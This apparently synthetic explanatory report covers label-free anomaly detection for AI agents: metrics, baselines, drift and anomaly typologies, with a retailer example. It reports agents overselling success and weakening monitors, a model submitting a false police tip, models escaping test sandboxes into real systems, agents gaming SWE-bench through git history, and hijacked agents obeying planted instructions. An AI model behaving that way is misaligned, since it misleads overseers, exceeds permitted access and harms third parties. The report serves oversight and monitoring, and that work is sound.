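# Detecting unusual behaviour in deployed AI agents without labelled examples: types of anomaly, detectors and their validation

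## What an anomaly is, and why agents are monitored without labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step the model picks an action, such as a web search, a database query or a payment, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process loan applications. Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find cases in a dataset that do not fit the rest. Bernoulli wrote about the problem in 1777, and computer security specialists began using anomaly detection to spot intruders in the late 1980s. Applied to agents, it means searching records of their actions for unusual behaviour so that a person can review it.

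A run, or trajectory, is everything an agent did on one task, in order. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a trajectory contains the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Many failures are visible only in these steps and not in the final answer. For example, a service agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment system has just returned an error.

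The example log records every run of a customer service agent at an invented retailer. The agent handles 10,000 customer requests a week. It looks up orders, checks the returns policy, issues refunds and writes replies. Nobody has marked the runs as good or bad, apart from a few that customers complained about.

### Anomalies, scores and alerts

*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) defines an anomaly as a case, or a group of cases, that is in some way unusual and does not fit the general patterns of the majority of the data. Fifty refunds that each look acceptable may therefore still form an anomaly as a group if they all go to one address. An anomaly is also relative to a particular dataset, because the majority sets the pattern, so a $900 refund that stands out in a bookshop's log would be routine in a furniture store's. The definition does not mention harm, and Foorthuis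 counts desired as well as undesired observations among the nine basic types of anomaly.

A detector turns this idea into numbers. Suppose the retailer would have wanted to stop 50 of the 10,000 runs in the example log, and a detector raises 200 alerts, 40 of them on those bad runs. These numbers illustrate the basic terms below.

| Term | Meaning | In the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | A number for each run; the higher it is, the worse the run fits the usual pattern | A run with 31 tool calls scores 0.97, a run with six scores 0.12 |
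| Threshold | The score above which a run raises an alert | At 0.90, 200 of the 10,000 runs raise an alert |
| Precision | The share of alerts that are real | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Recall | The share of real cases that raise an alert | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| AUROC | The chance that a random real case scores above a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.95, the bad run has the higher score in 95 of 100 such pairs |

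AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of normal runs that raise a false alert, at every threshold. It therefore doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it doesn't depend on how rare bad runs are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look better than it will be in use. If the same detector monitored a week with five bad runs instead of fifty, its AUROC and recall would stay the same, and it would catch four of the five. But it would still raise about 160 false alerts, so its precision would fall from 20% to roughly 2%.

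Precision and recall also depend on what "real" means. If reviewers agree that 180 of the 200 alerts point to unusual runs, the detector's precision is 90% for anomalies but still 20% for harm. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

### Three settings

What a detector can find depends a good deal on what its builders had to fit it with.

In supervised detection, a person decides beforehand what a bad run looks like, using examples of misbehaviour or at least a description of it. The standard case is a classifier trained on runs that people have marked as good or bad. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) also counts hand-written rules and language-model judges as supervised. A judge is a second model prompted to check for particular failures. As a hand-written rule, the retailer might flag any refund above $500 without a manager's approval.

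Detection from trusted runs needs no examples of bad behaviour. Trusted runs are those that later outcomes showed to have succeeded. In a refund task, for example, the parcel came back, the refund matched the invoice, and the customer did not write again. The detector learns what these runs have in common and scores each new run by how far it departs from them. This method requires someone to collect the outcomes, and it treats as normal only what the trusted runs cover. If none of them involves a gift card, the first correct gift-card refund will get a high score.

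With an unlabelled mix, the detector uses the whole log, including bad runs, and relies on most runs being ordinary. It needs no other data. This reliance is a weakness when the same error is common. If gift-card refunds make up a third of the log and the agent mishandles nearly all of them in the same way, the mishandling is a general pattern in the data, and the few correctly handled refunds are the anomalies.

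The term "label-free" covers both detection from trusted runs and detection from an unlabelled mix, because neither requires examples of failure. This use is slightly loose, since "this run succeeded" is a kind of label. Foorthuis uses "unsupervised" more strictly, for methods that work on the data at hand without prior model training, which excludes a detector fitted beforehand to trusted runs.

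### Why the labels are missing

Misbehaviour is rare, which is one obstacle to the simpler approach of labelling runs and training a classifier. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language-model judges to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the internal traffic of Transluce, the AI oversight lab that published the work. The judges looked for overselling, in which the agent gives a false or inflated account of its success, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens checks on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

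At those rates, someone reading sessions at random would need to read about 56 of the public ones to find one severe case of overselling, and about 1,000 of Transluce's. Because the rates differ so much between the two collections, a rate measured on somebody else's agents may not apply to one's own. The figures also cover only two behaviours, both of which Zhang chose in advance from sessions already reviewed.

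Reading the logs also takes a lot of time. Huo and colleagues note that the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), roughly the length of a novel. The retailer's runs are far shorter, but at five minutes each, a week's log would still take 833 hours to read, which is full-time work for 21 people. Two careful reviewers can also label the same run differently, because a request can produce different and equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. Some failures are also hard to find because they produce no error message.

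Operators can't always rely on complaints from the people an agent harms to supply labels, as one incident shows. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips on unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but it had seen nobody and the web page contained no description.

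This was a test, not a deployment, and no customer was using the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police department says Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the event, and told the department on October 7. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own test logs.

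So the record existed from the first night, but nobody labelled it for ten weeks. The police could not complain about a tip they did not know was false. A rule-based monitor that checked each of the model's instructions could well have passed the run. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but, as the company observed, they did not forbid submitting a form.

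New kinds of misbehaviour are the hardest part of the labelling problem, because spending more on reviewers does not solve it if they don't know what to look for. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests to see whether Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months because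 nobody had known to look for it.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found only these three cases and a fourth, from January. Because the search was for break-ins, it could miss other unusual behaviour, such as the false police tip, which was already weeks old by then but came to light only at the end of that month.

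Language-model judges have a similar blind spot. Zhong and colleagues tested one on a known exploit in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. Some agents had used the command "git log", which lists a project's past changes, to find the official repair and copy it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rated such an action as not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit. The test covered one exploit and one judge, and Zhong and colleagues claim only that nobody can count on a judge to catch a category of misbehaviour that its prompt has not prepared it for.

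The same caution applies to repairs made after an incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account of the October report, notes that the company has built tooling that blocked all the described cases in tests. The tooling is worth having, but the tests provide evidence only about cases that now have labels.

### Anomalous and harmful are different things

Label-free detectors need no labelled examples because they flag unusual behaviour and leave a person to judge whether it is harmful. Zhong and colleagues write that many of the distinctive patterns their own tool finds reflect legitimate differences in strategy. Whether a run is unusual is a separate question from whether it is harmful, and the example log contains runs with every combination of answers.

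| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual in the data** | *Harmless oddity.* A customer returns 40 items from nine orders; the agent needs 31 tool calls and gets everything right | *Odd and harmful.* The agent issues the same refund 60 times in a row |
| **Ordinary in the data** | *Ordinary run.* Order lookup, policy check, $30 refund, polite reply | *Harmful but ordinary-looking.* The agent invents a reason to approve a $30 refund after the deadline; the steps, amount and wording match those of hundreds of valid refunds |

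Most logs contain many harmless oddities, which take up reviewers' time, but a retailer can plan for that. Harmful runs that look ordinary are a more serious problem, and they limit every label-free method. A detector computes its score from the recorded features of a run. If a harmful run has the same features as hundreds of valid ones, it gets the same score, and any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag all of them. Some of the ten bad runs that the detector missed in the worked example may have fallen just short of the threshold, and a slightly lower one would catch those, but not the run with the invented refund reason.

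However, the operator partly determines how many runs fall into that cell, because whether a run is ordinary depends on what the log records and which other runs it is compared with. The late refund looks like any other if the retailer records only tool calls and amounts, but it may stand out once the log also includes the delivery date. Similarly, if the model was filling in contact forms on many of its randomly selected pages, a count of its actions would include the police tip as one more form, and only the text of the page would show that it concerned a murder.

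## Recording runs as data and choosing the baseline

A detector compares cases, so someone has to decide what counts as a case. It can be a single action, a run, one agent's work over a period, or everything a company's agents do in an hour. An anomaly at one level can be invisible at another. In the retailer's log, a call that issues a $30 refund is ordinary. If the agent issues that refund 60 times in one run, the run is unusual even though each call looks ordinary. If 400 customers each get one $30 refund between three and four in the morning, when ten would be usual, only the hourly count is unusual. And if the retailer ran ten copies of the agent, one of them with an outdated returns policy, that copy might approve 95% of requests while the others approve 80%. That difference would be visible only across many runs.

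Larger units also hide anomalies. The retailer pays out about $90,000 in refunds a week, so a mistaken $900 refund changes the weekly total by 1%.

The unit also determines when an alert can arrive. A detector that scores actions can hold a refund before the money is sent, while one that scores runs usually has to wait for the run to end. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for agents following instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. These detectors score finished sessions, so an analyst sees an alert only after the attack has happened.

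The safest approach is to record every action separately, with its time, run and agent version. The retailer can add actions up into runs and hours later, but it can't recover the actions from a total. The agent's identity is easy to lose. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such an agent and still struggle to tell which agent produced it.

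### The columns of the example log

All figures in the example log are invented. Of its 10,000 weekly runs, 6,000 are order lookups, 1,000 are address changes and 3,000 are refunds. Each row describes one run, and the number of steps includes the final reply.

| Run | Task | Tools called | Steps | Seconds | Refund amount | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lookup | Find order | 2 | 9 | – | 14 |
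| B | Address change | Find order, verify customer, change address | 4 | 21 | – | 11 |
| C | Refund | Find order, check policy, issue refund | 4 | 26 | $30 | 16 |
| D | Refund | 31 calls covering nine orders | 32 | 240 | $1,120 | 10 |
| E | Refund | Find order, check policy, issue refund 60 times | 63 | 190 | $1,800 | 3 |

Run D involves the customer who returned 40 items, and the agent handled it correctly. Run E is the repeated refund. Run C could be a valid refund or one with an invented reason, because both would produce the same row.

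Small decisions about how to define a column can change how unusual a run looks. The refund column holds the total for the run; if it held the amount of the last refund, run E would show $30. Storing the hour as a plain number makes runs at 23:00 and 00:00 look 23 hours apart when they are only one hour apart. The retailer can avoid this by treating the hour as a position on a circle.

### Five ways to represent a run

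The table above reduces each run to counts, categories and a list of tools. Other representations keep more detail about each run, but they need more access to the agent and more storage and computation.

| Representation | Access needed | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and categories | Basic tool log | Very low | Order and wording |
| Sequence of tool calls | Tool log in order | Low | Amounts and wording, unless added |
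| Text embeddings | Full text of messages and tool results | An extra model must process the text; privacy controls | Exact figures; reasons for a high score are hard to read off |
| Written reasoning | A model and provider that supply it | Similar to other text | Anything that influenced the action but was not written down |
| Internal activations | Access to the running model, usually on one's own servers | Very high if stored in full | Direct comparison between model versions; readability |

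*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these representations to monitor applications in which several agents pass work to one another. It records an event when the application or an agent starts or finishes, when an agent calls a model or a tool, and when an error occurs. It uses these events to compute 35 numbers for each agent's part in a run, including its duration, tool failures, token use and repeated actions. It also converts each model output into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

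The numbers are faster to process than the text. In the main tests, the detector that used numbers took 0.003 to 0.010 seconds per run, and the detector that used text took 0.013 to 0.079 seconds. The text detector was better at detecting poisoned documents in an agent's database, while the numeric detector was slightly better at detecting an attack that kept an agent following links.

Another advantage of counts is that nobody needs to store customers' messages. Some of the detectors in the study by Abbasi and colleagues use only tool names, the number of arguments in each call and the length of each result. But tool counts are the same whether the agent checks the returns policy before or after it issues the refund, so the retailer needs the sequence to notice the difference. Neither counts nor sequences would reveal that the agent had given the customer a false reason. An embedding of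 the reply might reveal this, but replies promising $30 and $300 often have almost the same embedding, so the amount is better kept in its own column.

Written reasoning can show why the agent took a step, if the model writes any and the provider passes it on. The amount of text also varies by model. Solomon and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini produced shorter logs than GPT-4o mini, and suggest this may be why their combined detector was worse at finding hallucinations in o3-mini's logs.

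Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A model with 60 layers of 8,000 numbers each would produce 480,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a run of 5,000 tokens would fill 4.8 gigabytes, and the retailer's weekly log would fill 48 terabytes. In practice, an operator would keep only a few layers or average over tokens, and would lose some of the detail that made activations attractive.

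### How averaging and scaling change what stands out

Averaging over steps is a common way to turn runs of different lengths into rows of the same width, but it can hide a single bad step. If one step in a run of *n* steps lies a distance *d* from the usual, the run's average moves by only *d*/*n*. The averages of ordinary runs also vary less as runs get longer, which partly offsets this. If steps vary independently with standard deviation σ, the averages have standard deviation σ/√*n*, so the bad step shifts the run's average by *d*/(σ√*n*) of those standard deviations. A step four standard deviations from normal therefore shifts the average of a four-step run by two standard deviations, but shifts that of a 64-step run by only half of one, which few detectors would flag.

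*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested this approach on agents' plans. A language model inserted one to three wrong steps into valid plans, and three standard label-free detectors then scored the averaged embeddings. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Anomalies made up 836 of the 1,836 plans, so flagging every plan would have scored 0.63, better than two of the three detectors. Advani attributes the low scores to the averaging, which is plausible, but the paper reports no test of the same detectors on separate steps, so the detectors themselves may be part of the problem.

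The retailer could instead score each step and keep the highest score. The bad step would then still show in the run's score, but long runs would tend to score higher because they have more chances to contain an odd step. If 1% of ordinary steps score above some level, about 4% of four-step runs and 47% of 63-step runs will contain such a step. The retailer would therefore need to compare runs of similar length.

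Scaling makes columns comparable, so that a difference of 200 seconds doesn't count for more than a difference of 20 steps just because the number is larger. But common scaling methods can suppress the extreme values that detectors rely on, according to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025). For example, nine refunds might run from $20 to $60 in steps of $5, with a tenth at $900. The usual method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The $900 refund raises both, so it ends up just under three standard deviations from the mean, and a rule that flags anything beyond three would miss it. With ten values, no refund could exceed three by this calculation, however large.

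Using the median and the median distance from it avoids the problem. The median refund is $42.50 and the median distance is $12.50, so the $900 refund is almost 69 times that distance from the median. In a log of 10,000 runs, one large refund would barely affect the standard deviation, but a few hundred would change it noticeably.

Scaling can also create anomalies. If ten of the 10,000 runs contain one harmless retry and the rest contain none, each of those ten has a retry count nearly 32 standard deviations above the mean. Once the columns are divided by their standard deviations, that one retry may outweigh every other column in the row.

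Reducing the number of columns can also hide unusual runs. Principal component analysis, a standard method, replaces the original columns with a few combinations that capture most of the variation. In the example log, steps and seconds rise together, so the method might keep one combined measure of run length and drop the rest. A run that took 12 steps in five seconds, perhaps because the agent did not wait for results, would differ from the others mainly in the variation that the method dropped.

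### Which past runs count as normal

Once runs are recorded, the operator has to choose the baseline, the past runs against which the detector compares new ones. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. According to Pogorelec, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at it. Roughly half reported keeping baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

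Abnormal AI, the security company that published the survey, sells behavioural detection, so it benefits if companies think they lack it. The answers are also self-assessments, so they reflect how confident security staff are, which may have little to do with how well their baselines work.

The simplest baseline is a recent window of unlabelled runs, including bad ones. It is up to date and covers customers' recent requests. A baseline of trusted runs contains fewer bad runs but is older. The retailer may have to wait a month to learn that a parcel came back and the customer did not complain, so its trusted runs show how the agent behaved a month ago. If the model changed last week, they include no runs from the new version.

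Selecting trusted runs by their outcomes can also let bad runs into the baseline. The late refund with the invented reason would meet all the retailer's criteria, partly because the customer is pleased with it, so it would be included.

A baseline for each type of task makes comparisons more precise. A 26-second lookup is slow for a lookup, but it is unremarkable among all 10,000 runs because many refunds take as long. For the same reason, the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing measurements and baselines for each agent. A customer-support agent might need counts of outgoing emails and of lookups across customers, and a coding agent might need counts of commands and code changes.

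Splitting gives each baseline less data. The retailer's 3,000 weekly refunds are plenty for a single baseline, but dividing them by hour of the day leaves an average of 125 per group, and far fewer at night. Splitting also depends on the task column being right. If the agent fills in that column and records a refund as a lookup, the detector will use the wrong baseline.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests a window of two to four weeks, which would give the retailer 20,000 to 40,000 runs. Solomon and colleagues used just over 2,000 simulated normal runs for each application. The retailer would collect that many in about a day and a half, but they would include only about 200 address changes and could miss the weekend. A window should cover at least one full cycle of the business, and even four weeks in autumn will not prepare a detector for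 returns after Christmas. AWS offers its advice as good practice, without experiments to support it, and recommends its own monitoring product.

### Bad runs in the baseline

Contamination is the presence of unnoticed anomalies in data that a detector treats as normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of an industrial machine that had already begun to degrade when engineers collected data from it. The more such cases the data contains, the wider the range of behaviour the detector accepts. An agent that has misread the returns policy since its first day presents the same problem, because there is no earlier period of correct behaviour to compare it with.

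Even a small share of bad runs in the baseline can hide a fault if those runs resemble one another. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 50 weekly bad runs have the same fault. A four-week baseline then contains 80 of them, only 0.2% of its runs. The next run with that fault will have 80 close matches, so a detector that scores each new run by its distance from the five most similar past runs will give it a low anomaly score. Eighty bad runs with nothing in common would weaken detection much less.

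Some methods try to clean the baseline first. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that most of them need a rough estimate of the share of bad data, which operators rarely have, and proposes a method that does not need one. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case and then tries to rebuild it, and tracks how closely each rebuilt case matches the original early in training. Anomalies should fall in sparse regions of the resulting space, and the method removes all the candidates it finds there.

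The retailer could use such a method to remove scattered faults. It is less suited to a fault that has produced 80 similar runs, because those may not be sparse. It may also remove rare but correct runs, such as the few gift-card refunds, so someone should check a sample of the removed runs.

### When the agent or its work changes

A baseline describes a particular agent doing particular work, and both change. The operator may not know when this happens. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update models and safety policies while the address that customers' software connects to stays the same. The retailer's agent could therefore start behaving differently even though the retailer had changed nothing.

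Solomon and colleagues measured how much a change to an application can disturb a fitted detector. They fitted the detector, LumiMAS, to normal runs of a trip-planning application, then made one of two changes to the application without refitting LumiMAS.

| Version of the application | Normal runs that raised an alert | Anomalous runs that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25% | 95% |
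| One agent's description reworded | 27% | 90% |
| Weather tool added | 89% | 100% |

Rewording the description made little difference. Adding the weather tool raised recall to 100%, but only because almost every run now raised an alert. The detector already had too many false alarms. At the retailer's volume, a false alarm rate of 25% would mean about 2,500 a week, and 89% about 8,900. The test covered one application and one example of each change, and did not include a new model, but it does show that a harmless addition can make a detector useless.

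The way a detector encodes tools is one possible cause. Abbasi and colleagues tested a representation that counts calls to each tool known from training, so a run that uses only new tools becomes a row of zeros. Another detector assigned every new tool to a single "unknown" entry that was absent from its training data. When fewer than about half of the calls in the test data used known tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed, and thresholds set on the training data failed. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal. Most of these detectors learned from labelled attacks, so the 50% figure may not apply to label-free detectors, but a row of zeros is just as uninformative for label-free detectors.

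Drift of this kind usually raises alerts across all tasks at once. The retailer normally gets about 29 alerts a day. If it gets 900 on the day of an update, spread over lookups, address changes and refunds, the update is the most likely cause. A rise only in gift-card refunds would suggest a narrower cause. AWS therefore recommends showing alerts and deployments together. A broad rise may still reflect a real problem, because an update can make an agent worse at everything.

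AWS also distinguishes three kinds of drift, which call for different responses. The retailer may get more refund requests after a sale. The same request should get a different answer after the returns policy changes. Or the agent's replies may get worse while the requests and the policy stay the same, which is the only case where the agent is at fault.

A detector can also miss unusual runs after the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that a baseline from an old model can give a false sense of coverage. If the old model needed 12 steps for a typical refund and the new one needs four, a run in which the new model loops for 12 steps would look normal.

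The paper's remedy is to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one before letting the agent resume. This may be reasonable for an agent that moves large sums, but it would leave the retailer without customer service in the meantime. The retailer could instead run the new version on stored requests, using test copies of the payment and order systems, before switching over.

Stored requests also provide a direct measure of change. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions of a system as the share of requests for which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action:

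*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If 40 of 500 stored requests get a different type of outcome after an update, *D* is 8%, and the retailer has 40 cases to inspect, some of which may be improvements. *D* would not count a change from a $30 refund to a $300 one, since both outcomes authorise a refund, so the paper recommends checking correctness separately. Agents can also vary between attempts at the same request, so the retailer should run the old version twice to measure that variation. If 6% of outcomes differ between those two runs, a *D* of 8% is only weak evidence that the update changed the agent's behaviour.

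### How often to refresh the baseline

Even without a sudden change, a fixed baseline goes out of date. AWS warns that a detector whose baseline is frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

Refreshing the baseline too quickly has the opposite fault, because the baseline absorbs misbehaviour that develops gradually. Suppose the agent keeps notes on past cases and treats generous refunds as precedents, so that the average refund rises by 3% a week. The retailer raises an alert if the average is 20% above the baseline. If the baseline is always the previous week's average, there is never an alert, even though the average refund more than doubles in 26 weeks. A fixed baseline would trigger an alert in the seventh week, but it could also trigger one if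 the retailer had merely started selling more expensive goods.

The retailer can keep a rolling baseline for judging individual runs and a fixed baseline, checked by hand, for comparing averages each month. When the two give different results, a person has to find out why.

The rolling baseline also needs a rule for which runs to include. It is better to exclude only the runs that reviewers judged harmful than to include everything, which would admit known misbehaviour, or to exclude every run that raised an alert. If every alert were excluded, harmless oddities would never become part of normal, and the baseline would get narrower with each refresh. With harmless runs included, the customer with 40 returns counts as a precedent the next time someone sends back a lot of clothes.

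## Naming the kinds of deviation to look for

Runs can be unusual in different ways. A retailer's agent may take 400 steps in one run, and in another it may change a customer's address and also issue a refund. A detector that measures run length will find the first run but miss the second. The retailer therefore needs to decide which kinds of deviation to look for before it picks detectors.

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds of anomaly in four real accounting ledgers and had nine label-free detectors rank the entries from most to least suspicious. In the largest ledger, of about 280,000 entries, three detectors put an average of 98 planted anomalies in their top 100, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of one kind, entries for an account that had never appeared before. An auditor who read those 100 entries would have seen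 almost none of the extreme amounts or odd pairs of accounts.

Gronewald and colleagues classified their planted anomalies with Foorthuis's typology, which draws on about 250 years of publications on anomalies. The typology is the most detailed general scheme available, and the retailer can use it to check which types of anomaly its detectors cover.

### Five dimensions and nine types

Foorthuis describes every anomaly along five dimensions. One is the data type, which is whether the columns in which the case deviates hold numbers, categories or both. In the example log, steps, seconds and refund amounts are numbers, while the task and the tools are categories. Customer numbers are also categories, because averaging them would be meaningless.

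The cardinality of relationship describes whether one column is enough to reveal the deviation. A run of 400 steps is unusual whatever its other columns contain, so it is a univariate anomaly. In a multivariate anomaly, each value is common and only the combination is unusual. Foorthuis gives the example of a dog recorded as a pregnant male puppy.

Foorthuis uses the anomaly level to distinguish atomic anomalies, which are single cases, from aggregate anomalies, which are groups of cases that deviate together. The members of such a group usually look normal individually.

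The data structure is how the cases relate to one another. They may be independent rows, points in a time series, texts, or items linked in a network. The data distribution is how the values are spread. In a shop that sold only socks and coats, refunds would cluster around $10 and $200, so a $90 refund would be unusual without being high or low. Traditional methods for finding extreme values often miss such cases.

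The first three dimensions produce the nine types. Three data types, two cardinalities and two levels would give 12 combinations, but Foorthuis leaves out the three in which a group deviates in a single column, because it usually takes a second column, such as a time or a customer number, to form a group. Data structure and distribution then divide the nine types into 63 subtypes. Types I, II and III have two each, and Type IX has 22.

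| Type | Foorthuis's name | Instance in the example log |
|---|---|---|
| I | Uncommon number | A run takes 400 steps |
| II | Uncommon class | The agent calls a tool it has never called before |
| III | Simple mixed data | A run takes 400 steps and includes a tool the agent has never called before |
| IV | Multidimensional numerical | A run takes 3 steps and lasts 600 seconds |
| V | Multidimensional categorical | An address change includes a call to the refund tool |
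| VI | Multidimensional mixed data | A lookup takes 4 steps and 26 seconds, which is typical of a refund |
| VII | Aggregate numerical | From Tuesday noon onwards, runs take five seconds longer than before |
| VIII | Aggregate categorical | One of ten copies of the agent approves 95% of refund requests, while the others approve 80% |
| IX | Aggregate mixed data | In one evening, 40 customers each get a change of address and, within five minutes, a refund |

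The type of a run depends on the other runs in the log. The three-step run is Type IV only if 600 seconds is not unusual in itself. For example, runs of eight or more steps might often last that long because the agent waited ten minutes for a customer to send a photo of a damaged item. If no other run came near 600 seconds, the duration alone would be unusual and the run would be Type I.

In the Type VI row's lookup, only the combination is rare. Such a run can even be a high-density anomaly, which lies among the most normal cases in the data.

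### Choosing the simplest type

Without a further rule, most anomalies would belong to several types. If the agent calls a new tool during a lookup at two in the afternoon, the log can't already contain that tool combined with a lookup or with that hour. The run would count as Type V and Type VI as well as Type II, although the new tool is the only unusual thing about it.

Foorthuis's rule is to choose the simplest type that captures the case. A type is simpler if it involves one column rather than several, only numbers or only categories rather than a mix, independent rows rather than linked ones, or a single case rather than a group. A run can still have two types if it deviates in two separate sets of columns.

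The fifty refunds that all go to one address are harder to classify. If the log has a column for the address, the fifty runs look like a group, which suggests one of the aggregate types. They may be Type VIII, because this address is linked to fifty refunds while others are linked to one or two. For the same reason, Foorthuis classifies a person with seven jobs in a set of income records as Type VIII.

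But the refunds can be described more simply using the address column alone, where nearly every value occurs once or twice and one occurs fifty times. Foorthuis calls this a deviant repeater, a value that is unusual because it is frequent where most values are rare. It is a subtype of Type II, so under the rule the refunds count as Type II. The retailer can find them by counting how often each address occurs, without any method for comparing groups of runs.

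The subtype matters as much as the type. A detector that looks for rare categories would find a tool the agent had never called before, which is also Type II, but it would give the fifty refunds some of the lowest anomaly scores in the log because their address is the most common one.

A small change in the facts can change the classification. If the address belongs to a parcel shop that usually handles fifty refunds a week, the number is normal. But if all fifty arrive within an hour, the deviation is visible only when the address and time are considered together, so the refunds are Type IX.

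The type also depends on what each row of the table describes. In a log with one row per run, the 400 refunds between three and four in the morning are a Type IX anomaly, because they are visible only when task and time are considered together. In a table with one row per hour, the same refunds appear as a single row with an extreme refund count, which is a Type I anomaly.

*A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2018) describes a similar simplification for a value that jumps to a new level and stays there. No single value stands out, but subtracting each value from the next turns the jump into one extreme number. The retailer has already done something like this by counting steps. In a log with one row per action, a run of 400 steps is 400 rows, each of which may look ordinary, and the count reduces them to one number.

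Adding a column or changing the unit can therefore let a simple threshold catch a deviation that would otherwise need a specialised detector. But someone has to think of the column beforehand.

### Two other schemes

The most common alternative has three classes and comes from a 2009 survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar. As *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) summarises it, a point anomaly is a single observation unusual in isolation. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in comparison with related observations, such as a summer temperature that would be normal in winter. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that is unusual as a whole, even if each one is normal.

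Foorthuis objects that the classes overlap, because a collective anomaly can also be contextual, and that they are very broad, because all of Types I to VI can appear as point anomalies. Both objections are fair. If the retailer knows only that a detector finds point anomalies, it doesn't know whether the detector can handle categorical data.

However, the three classes have the advantage that an analyst must say which column is the context before calling something a contextual anomaly. Foorthuis treats this requirement as a defect. In Foorthuis's scheme, a 26-second lookup is Type VI, which records only that a category and some numbers do not belong together. If the retailer instead calls it a contextual anomaly with the task as its context, the retailer knows to compare it with other lookups.

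*A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) adapts this scheme to software logs. It divides point anomalies into log messages with unusual fixed wording and those with an unusual value inserted into that wording. An error message that has never appeared before has unusual wording, which corresponds to Type II. A familiar message with a refund of $9,000 has an unusual value, which corresponds to Type I. The taxonomy covers contextual anomalies only in logs that a single process writes in order. If ten copies of an agent wrote to one log, the retailer would have to separate their messages before looking for contextual anomalies.

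The second alternative comes from *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which compares 30 detectors on 57 datasets. It uses four kinds of artificial anomaly to find out which detector suits which kind. Each kind is generated by an exact procedure, which makes it easier to compare with Foorthuis's types.

For local anomalies, Han and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the normal data and multiplied its covariance by five, so the anomalies have the same centres as the normal cases but spread about 2.2 times as far in every direction. For global anomalies, they drew each column's value at random between 1.1 times the column's minimum and 1.1 times its maximum.

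Dependency anomalies keep the usual values in each column but lose the relationship between columns. In the retailer's log, where steps and seconds rise together, a generated dependency anomaly would look like the run with three steps and 600 seconds. To generate clustered anomalies, Han and colleagues multiplied the average of the normal data by five. If normal runs averaged four steps and 20 seconds, the anomalies would cluster around 20 steps and 100 seconds.

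| Class | Closest of the nine types | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Point | I to VI | Covers six types at once |
| Contextual | IV, V and VI | The types do not record which column is the context; groups can be contextual too |
| Collective | VII, VIII and IX | Can also be contextual |
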